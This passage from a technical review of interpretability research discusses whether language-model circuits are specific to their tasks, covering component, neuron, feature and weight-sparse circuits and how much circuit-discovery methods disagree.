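| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

When circuits are made of components, removing another task's circuit harms a task about as much as removing its own. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points, while the other three have gaps near zero.

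Neuron circuits are only partly specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. Part of that reduction probably comes from the two ARC tasks, which are very similar but count as separate tasks. The average gap between the effects of removing a task's own neurons and another task's neurons also includes IOI, which lost no accuracy when its own neurons were removed.

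Neither components nor neurons give a circuit that is both consistent across a task's examples and specific to that task. A component circuit includes most of the components that are important in any one example, but these circuits differ little between tasks. Neuron circuits differ more between tasks, but each contains only a small fraction of the neurons that score highly on a given example.

Han and colleagues also found task-specific neurons in much larger models. After they removed language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. But they ranked neurons for each task as a whole, so their results don't show whether the same neurons matter from one example to the next.

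### How inconsistent the neurons are

The low figure for neurons depends partly on the cut-off. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10 per cent is about 24,000 neurons per example, probably far more than most of these tasks need. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the 24,000 may hardly affect the answer, and small errors in their scores could determine which of them fall in the top 10 per cent.

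A stricter cut-off raises consistency only a little. Judging from the paper's circuit sizes, recurring neurons make up about 4 per cent of an example's circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B at a 10 per cent cut-off, and at most 15 per cent at a 1 per cent cut-off. For ARC Challenge, the share stays below 2 per cent even at the 1 per cent cut-off.

Estimation error is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency between examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, without gradient approximation and separately for each IOI sentence. The effects still varied widely from sentence to sentence. This evidence is indirect, because they studied connections instead of neurons.

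The overlap between neuron circuits is also hard to interpret because the circuits can differ greatly in size. The IoU was at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which reached 0.35 to 0.56. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 170 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900, so their IoU couldn't exceed 0.03 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. On average, each of the other tasks' circuits contained 63 of the ARC Challenge neurons, though much of this overlap comes from ARC Easy.

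### Removing most of a model's MLP blocks

EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks that the overlap between circuits almost guarantees some of the component results. In the Gemma models, the circuits for any two tasks have an IoU of at least 0.62, and those for Boolean logic and IOI can be identical, in which case no removal experiment could distinguish them.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks. Removing it leaves only attention heads, and such a model probably couldn't add. The random control set is meant to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but none are left to choose from. The circuit's high necessity therefore doesn't show that its blocks matter more than other blocks would.

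Such heavy damage can also hide a difference between circuits. In the first version of the paper, which used plain edge attribution patching, Llama-3.2-3B lost 99 per cent on addition without the addition circuit and an average of 99 per cent without one of the others. On ARC Challenge, it lost 41 points without that task's own circuit and an average of 40 without one of the others. The latest version gives the intact model's accuracy on ARC Challenge as 69 per cent, so either loss would bring it close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

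Results from smaller circuits suggest that heavy damage does hide such differences. When Li and Subramani limited each circuit to the top 1 per cent of components, removing the addition circuit harmed addition more than other tasks in most models. At 5 per cent and above, removing a component circuit mostly harmed its own task and the others equally.

The RelP component circuits have a different weakness. Their necessity is 0.11, which means that removing a circuit harms its task only slightly more than removing random components does. We therefore can't learn much from these circuits about whether a circuit is specific to its task.

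### Shared components and those that only one task uses

For each pair of circuits, Li and Subramani also removed the shared components and the exclusive components separately. Removing the shared components caused the largest loss on every task except addition.

Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors, it also affected the task itself little more than removing a random set of components did. Li and Subramani suggest that the scoring method either selected these components by mistake or found components that are relevant to the task but not important enough to support it alone.

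Addition is the exception. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced addition accuracy by 95 per cent and accuracy on the other tasks by 25 per cent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains every MLP block, while the other circuits contain only 16 to 21, so the components exclusive to addition include roughly 7 to 12 MLP blocks, depending on which task it is paired with. The other tasks can apparently do without much of what these blocks compute.

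Addition may also be easier to disrupt. The model has to produce the exact sum, which it would almost never guess, whereas guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time on Boolean logic and 25 per cent on a question with four options. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of MLP blocks that addition shares with other tasks, or use a multiple-choice version of addition.

### The shared core of Llama-3.2-3B

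In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads. To see what the heads attend to, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded each head's attention from the last token.

Head 4.10 is an attention sink, a head that attends mostly to the first token, which here is a marker for the beginning of the text. On average, it gives 76 per cent of its attention to this marker and only 10 per cent to the body of the prompt. The marker carries the same information in every prompt, so it carries no information about the task. The head's importance must come from the rest of its attention, or from changes in how much attention the marker receives.

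Head 15.18, by contrast, puts 74 per cent of its attention on the body of the prompt. It puts 34 per cent on the digits in the addition task, 47 per cent on the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and 47 per cent on the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the first token and the body. In the three multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer letters more than about 90 per cent of the model's heads do.

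Head 15.18 could be a general-purpose head that moves relevant information to the end of the prompt, much like the heads that Mohapatra and Bassett switched from one fact to another. But attention shows only where a head reads from, and Li and Subramani didn't test what this head writes or whether later components use its output the same way in each task. They also left the 14 MLP blocks for future work, so most of the shared core remains unexplained.

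### Two methods, two circuits for the same task

EAP-IG and RelP often select different components for the same task. Their component circuits for the same task overlap less (average IoU 0.23) than EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks (average IoU 0.56).

IOI in Gemma 2 2B shows how this happens. The EAP-IG circuit has about 22 components, of which 21 are MLP blocks. The RelP circuit is almost the same size but has about 17 heads and 4 MLP blocks. The two circuits can share at most 5 components, which would give an IoU of 0.13. RelP circuits also tend to be in later layers.

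There is no clear reason to prefer RelP's component circuits or EAP-IG's. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared fast scores for IOI with the effects of actually patching each MLP output in GPT-2 Large, and found a correlation of 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for plain attribution patching. They didn't test EAP-IG, which corrects some of the same errors. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement, and RelP gave more faithful circuits in almost every setting. In the removal experiments, however, the EAP-IG components mattered far more than the RelP ones when compared with random sets, though this may only be because removing many MLP blocks is especially destructive.

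An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches for the same task agree. If an addition circuit found with EAP-IG and an IOI circuit found with RelP had an IoU of 0.2, that would be about the same as the IoU between two addition circuits found with those two methods. Using one method for both tasks makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on what that method tends to select. When Li and Subramani used RelP throughout, the average IoU between tasks was about 0.38 instead of 0.56.

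The disagreement can be much larger when researchers search for it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that perform IOI, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier set. They found two sets of about 1,200 connections each. GPT-2 chose the right name every time when either set was kept and all other connections were zeroed. The sets shared 96 connections, for an IoU of 0.04, about twice the overlap expected by chance.

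Removing either set left accuracy at about 46 per cent, roughly the level of guessing between the two names, even though more than 90 per cent of the other set remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the many other connections interfere with the set that remains. A task can therefore fail after a removal even when most of an alternative circuit is still in place. The result shows that two circuits can perform the same task with almost nothing in common, but not how often ordinary searches would find circuits with so little overlap, because the penalty was designed to produce such pairs.

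### Features instead of neurons

If neurons are inconsistent because each one represents several things, sparse autoencoder features might be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B. Google has published sparse autoencoders for every layer of this model.

The features behaved much like neurons. Their average Reuse@P was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons and at least 91 per cent for components on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where Reuse@P was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and about zero for components. Autoencoders with four times as many features were no more consistent on the three tasks tested.

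Feature circuits reached this result with about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons. However, they were also drawn from a smaller starting set. Li and Subramani took 10 per cent of all the neurons, but considered only the features whose activity differed between the two prompts, roughly 1,100 to 3,100 per example, and took 10 per cent of those. The difference in circuit size therefore doesn't mean that features can describe the tasks with fewer units. When Arora and colleagues compared circuits of different sizes directly, neuron circuits needed no more units than feature circuits to reach the same faithfulness.

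The IOI results suggest one reason why few features recur. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas removing each sentence's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the wording of the template, while the features that select the name vary with the sentence. This is plausible, since the names themselves vary, but each sentence's own top features were also the larger set, so removing them would probably do more damage in any case.

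Consistency may partly measure how similar the prompts are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rewording a task can produce a substantially different circuit, because different templates activate different parts of the model. The addition prompts all follow the same pattern, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", so the results don't show whether the same components would recur if the wording varied.

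The autoencoders also leave between 6 and 53 per cent of the variation in the residual stream unexplained, depending on the layer. The experiment removed features but kept this unexplained part intact. If that part contained information about the task, the features would seem less necessary than they are.

### Why the component circuits overlap

One explanation is that MLP blocks perform general functions that nearly every task requires, such as converting tokens into a usable form or supplying stored knowledge. The shared core of Llama-3.2-3B fits this explanation, as does the backbone of MLP blocks that Hanna and colleagues found in the circuits for grammar and reasoning.

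Li and Subramani also studied OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model with public checkpoints, over the course of its training. They measured how much of each example's circuit consisted of components found in at least 95 per cent of examples. This share was highest, at 44 to 67 per cent, during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model was still close to guessing on addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks. It later fell to 26 per cent or less for the rest of the main training run. Components can recur across the examples of a task that the model hasn't learned, so recurrence alone isn't evidence of a learned procedure.

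Another possible explanation is superposition, in which two tasks use different features in the same MLP block. The neuron results support this, because tasks that share most of their blocks share few of the important neurons inside them. But feature circuits were not clearly more specific than neuron circuits, so either superposition is only part of the explanation or the autoencoders didn't separate the features well enough.

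The overlap in damage could also be an artefact of ablating with zeros. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment, replacing each component's output with its average over the corrupted prompts of the task being tested. For components, the losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 and the specificity gaps stayed small, so zeros are not the main cause. But averages have the same underlying problem as zeros, because they also erase everything in a block's output that varies between prompts, whichever task it serves.

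Finally, the tasks may overlap because the model reuses the same operations. Li and Subramani point out that low specificity is a failure only if we assume that each task should have its own circuit. Training may favour operations for retrieving and combining information that work in many settings, and reusing them could help a model handle tasks it hasn't seen. The shared core would then be worth studying for its own sake. Intervening there would also be risky, because editing a block's weights to change one fact could affect many other behaviours. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less directly to methods that change a single direction in the model's activations.

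Their experiments can't separate real reuse from general infrastructure or superposition, because removing a component removes all its functions at once. A transfer test could, like the one in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà used an English signal for plural subjects to change Spanish verbs. If head 15.18 does the same job in addition and IOI, a change to its output that makes later components use a different number in addition should correspond to a change that makes them use a different name in IOI. If the tasks only happen to share the head, the two changes should lie in unrelated directions and affect different later components.

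## Whether one circuit per task is a meaningful way to divide a model

Researchers can look for a circuit for any task they can write prompts for, but that doesn't make tasks a good way to divide a model. In a meaningful division, different methods would find the same parts, and researchers could remove or change what one part does without disturbing the others. The parts would also combine, so knowing how a model does two tasks would help predict what it does on a third. Dividing the body into organs meets these conditions fairly well, while dividing it into equal cubes gives well-defined parts without distinct functions.

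### Causal tests and arbitrary tasks

The best argument for per-task circuits is that they pass causal tests. Hanna and colleagues compare circuits because they consider a circuit necessary and sufficient for its task, and therefore the whole mechanism behind it. But components that pass both tests for one task can be just as necessary for other tasks, as many of the component circuits in Li and Subramani's removal experiments were.

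Some circuits have also led to predictions that held outside the original task. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads in IOI also worked in a task about colours, and a signal for plural subjects, calculated from English sentences, changed the model's verbs in Spanish. In both cases, though, a single connection or signal carried over, not the whole circuit.

The main argument against per-task circuits is that researchers choose the tasks. Researchers wrote the IOI template, and nothing in a model's training separates it from other text about people and gifts. The model may use several mechanisms for prompts that look like one task to a person.

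*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this by splitting tasks such as IOI into variants, finding a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and running it on the others. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to the others in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In all three models, there were pairs of IOI variants where neither circuit worked on the other variant. Nainani and colleagues found no such failure in GPT-2 small, where repeating the correct name only added connections to the IOI circuit. The difference may be due to the models, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work which found that IOI templates fall into families with similar circuits and that the main source of variation depends on the model.

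A search over the whole task would merge such variants into one circuit, and a good average score could hide a poor fit to some of them. For example, a circuit that matches the model on 90 per cent of prompts and fails completely on the rest scores 0.9 overall but 0 on that remainder. Chen and colleagues write that a circuit that is faithful on a task is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of its prompts, but that doesn't follow if faithfulness is an average.

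### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Nobody can test every subgraph of a language model to see whether a behaviour has only one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough for an exhaustive search. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

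They tested each subgraph by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the subgraph alone still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits as a series of logic gates, and accepted an interpretation if every neuron's activation consistently matched the value of its gate. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

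Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could carry out its steps. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidates by changing the values of the neurons assigned to an intermediate step and checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different assignments of neurons.

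The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits first from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because each gate had less spare capacity. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

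These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can pass the test easily. Two circuits also count as different even if only one connection differs, so the 85 circuits could be small variations on a few designs. But alternative circuits in a language model can be very different, since the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 had almost no connections in common.

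One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply works if the aim is to predict a model's behaviour, but less well if the aim is to remove a behaviour, because a model with several routes to the same output can lose one and still produce that output through the others.

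Another reply is to prefer the simplest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in stricter tests that also require a justification for what an explanation leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that many circuits can fit one interpretation and proposes comparing families of circuits instead of individual ones.

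Comparing the whole family of workable circuits for each task would change how we interpret the overlap between tasks. Suppose two tasks both need head 1 and either head 2 or head 3. A search that returns one circuit per task might find heads 1 and 2 for one task and heads 1 and 3 for the other, for an IoU of 0.33. It might also find heads 1 and 2 for both, for an IoU of 1. The tasks have identical requirements in both cases, but we could see this only by comparing the families.

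### Circuits of single neurons

Other ways of dividing a model differ in what the parts are and in whether researchers have to name a task to find them.

| Approach | Parts | What researchers start from |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits | Single MLP neurons | A task or a prompt |
| Feature graphs | Features learned by an auxiliary network | One prompt |
| Weight decomposition | Simple sets of weights that add up to the model | General input data |
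| Weight-sparse models | Neurons and channels with few connections | A specially trained model, then a task |

Neuron circuits are still defined by task, but they are made of smaller parts. Arora and colleagues found that the size of these circuits depends heavily on where in an MLP block researchers look. The block first computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them into the output that it adds to the residual stream. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers in the output.

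Their explanation is that the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with single neurons. Nothing similar applies to single numbers in the output. This may be why Hanna and colleagues found such large circuits when they used those numbers as units.

Arora and colleagues also measured completeness, which tests whether the circuit is necessary:

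completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m is the logit difference and m₀ is its value when every unit is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because the behaviour disappears completely without it. The circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 0, so it was necessary as well as sufficient for agreement. However, it contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain how attention heads find the subject.

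They also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this prompt, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

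The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found for the same question using features in a Claude model. It is encouraging that features in one model and neurons in another give the same steps, but Arora and colleagues knew which steps to expect when they chose the 23 neurons by hand. Their account does not cover the other 234 neurons, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

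### Feature graphs for a single prompt

The method behind the Claude result doesn't require a task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder and treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants for one prompt. The effects of features on later features and on the output then add up linearly, so researchers can draw them as a graph.

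Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit this method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but point out that it doesn't fully explain why heads attend where they do. Later work traced attention back to pairs of features, but the results were rarely simple because the features were spread over several heads. The transcoder also reproduces the model imperfectly, which leaves error terms in the graph that nobody can interpret.

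A graph for one prompt also can't show which parts the model reuses. Researchers can calculate the connections between features directly from the weights, which are the same for every prompt, but many of those connections are side effects of superposition and do nothing useful. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports that removing the least effective 70 per cent of the connections increased the model's loss by only about 0.01. It also reports that helpful and harmful connections occur at every strength, so researchers can't pick out the important ones by size. They therefore have to trace many prompts and compare the graphs, which means they still have to decide which prompts belong together.

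### Dividing the weights without naming a task

Because a model's weights are the same for every input, they might contain parts that don't depend on any choice of task or prompt. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes all the weights θ of a network as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a set of weights for the whole network. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. For each input, the method estimates which components matter most, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's.

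Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, pursue the same aims in a different way. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, their version uses much simpler pieces and learns how important each one is for an input, instead of always keeping a fixed number. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the output of a weight matrix for an input x as

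y = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where v_c is the direction that piece c reads from, u_c is the direction it writes to, and g_c indicates whether it takes part in processing this input. A piece might, for example, read whether the subject is plural and write a signal that favours plural verbs.

Older methods of factorising matrices also split weights into simple pieces. Braun and colleagues object that the most common one, singular value decomposition, works on only one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms in superposition. It never produces more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, but a model in superposition represents more features than that.

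With this approach, researchers would decompose the model once, then record which components each task uses. This could make comparisons between tasks much cleaner, because the overlap wouldn't depend on a separate search for each task. The approach began with toy models, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since applied it to a language model.

It's less clear that the components are the model's real parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls components that meet its criteria good candidates for mechanisms. Different decompositions could meet the criteria equally well, in the same way that many circuits computed XOR. When each component belongs to a single matrix, researchers still have to work out which components in different layers form one mechanism.

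### Models trained so that circuits come apart

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

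They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few units as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well.

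The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause an error. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The circuit therefore explains behaviour outside the prompts used to find it.

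Gao and colleagues don't report how much the 20 circuits overlap. They say that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models. The number of connections gives a rough idea of how much other tasks could use the same parts. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Removing a circuit severely harms its own task, but only a test on the other 19 tasks would show whether the damage is limited to that task.

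*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. If so, training for sparsity makes circuits easier to read but doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids task circuits because one weight can contribute differently to many of them. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

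Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model together with layers that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. Gao and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

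### One fact in several kinds of question

Even a single fact may not correspond to a single part of a model. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* whether a model uses the same units to recall that Paris is the capital of France when it answers an open question, fills in a blank or chooses from a list.

They began with training. If all tasks draw on one store of facts, a model that knows a fact in one task should also know it in any other task it has learned:

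E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other tasks), E(t))

E(f, t) is the point in training when the model first reliably recalls fact f in task t, and E(t) is the point when it has learned the task. In OLMo-3-7B, 47.9 per cent of 1,031 combinations of fact and task broke this rule.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a task counts as learned once the model recalls 25 per cent of its facts. The model can still fail on up to three-quarters of the facts at that point, and each failure counts as a violation if the model already recalls that fact in another task. Some of these violations may occur because the model hasn't fully learned the task, rather than because it stores the facts separately.

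The second experiment looked for the units behind each combination of fact and task in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Elhelo and colleagues learned a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons by minimising

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + β · size

The necessity term penalises a mask if the model still outputs the answer after the selected units are set to zero. To test sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" with a meaningless placeholder, copy in the selected units' activations from the original prompt, and penalise the mask if this doesn't restore the answer. The specificity term penalises effects on other facts in the same task and on the same fact in other tasks.

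For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected units reduced accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on other facts and other tasks fell by no more than 8 per cent. Copying the units' activations into the corrupted prompt recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. These tests used paraphrased prompts that had not been used in the search. The other models and relations gave similar results.

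The masks for different tasks have no units in common only because the search excluded any unit already selected for another task. The experiment did show that each task still depended on some of the remaining units. With this many neurons to choose from, the search might also separate two groups of paraphrases of the same question. Running it on such groups would show how much of the separation is due to the task.

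Tasks that require choosing or judging an answer were harder to separate than tasks that require producing one. Elhelo and colleagues scored each mask on a scale where 0 means a complete loss on the target with no side effects, and higher scores mean worse separation. Scores averaged 0.21 for choosing or judging and 0.11 for producing. Facts that the model first learned to produce were also more likely to carry over to other tasks during training than facts it first learned to recognise.

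The model may be able to retrieve the same fact using separate sets of units. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the units for a task reduced accuracy on questions about landmarks by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. Removing the units for whichever other task did the most damage reduced accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning. Picking the most damaging task for each fact inflates both of these latter figures, and may inflate the one for reasoning more if accuracy varies more when the model reasons in writing. Still, the results suggest that reasoning lets the model use units it would normally use for other kinds of question.

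### Separate neurons inside shared blocks

These results are compatible with the heavy overlap between component circuits because the two experiments examine different units. Elhelo and colleagues select individual neurons, so two tasks can have completely separate masks inside the same MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found a similar contrast between their component circuits and neuron circuits.

The specificity term also keeps general-purpose units out of the masks, because it discourages the search from selecting a head whose removal would harm every task. In the sufficiency test, the rest of the model keeps running, including any shared components. The selected units may therefore supply only what is particular to one fact in one kind of question, while shared components process the prompt and produce the answer.

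The size of the unit also affects model editing. Editing a whole MLP block risks the side effects that Li and Subramani describe, but editing only the neurons behind one kind of question could leave the old fact in place for another. The model might then give the corrected answer to an open question but still pick the old one from a list.
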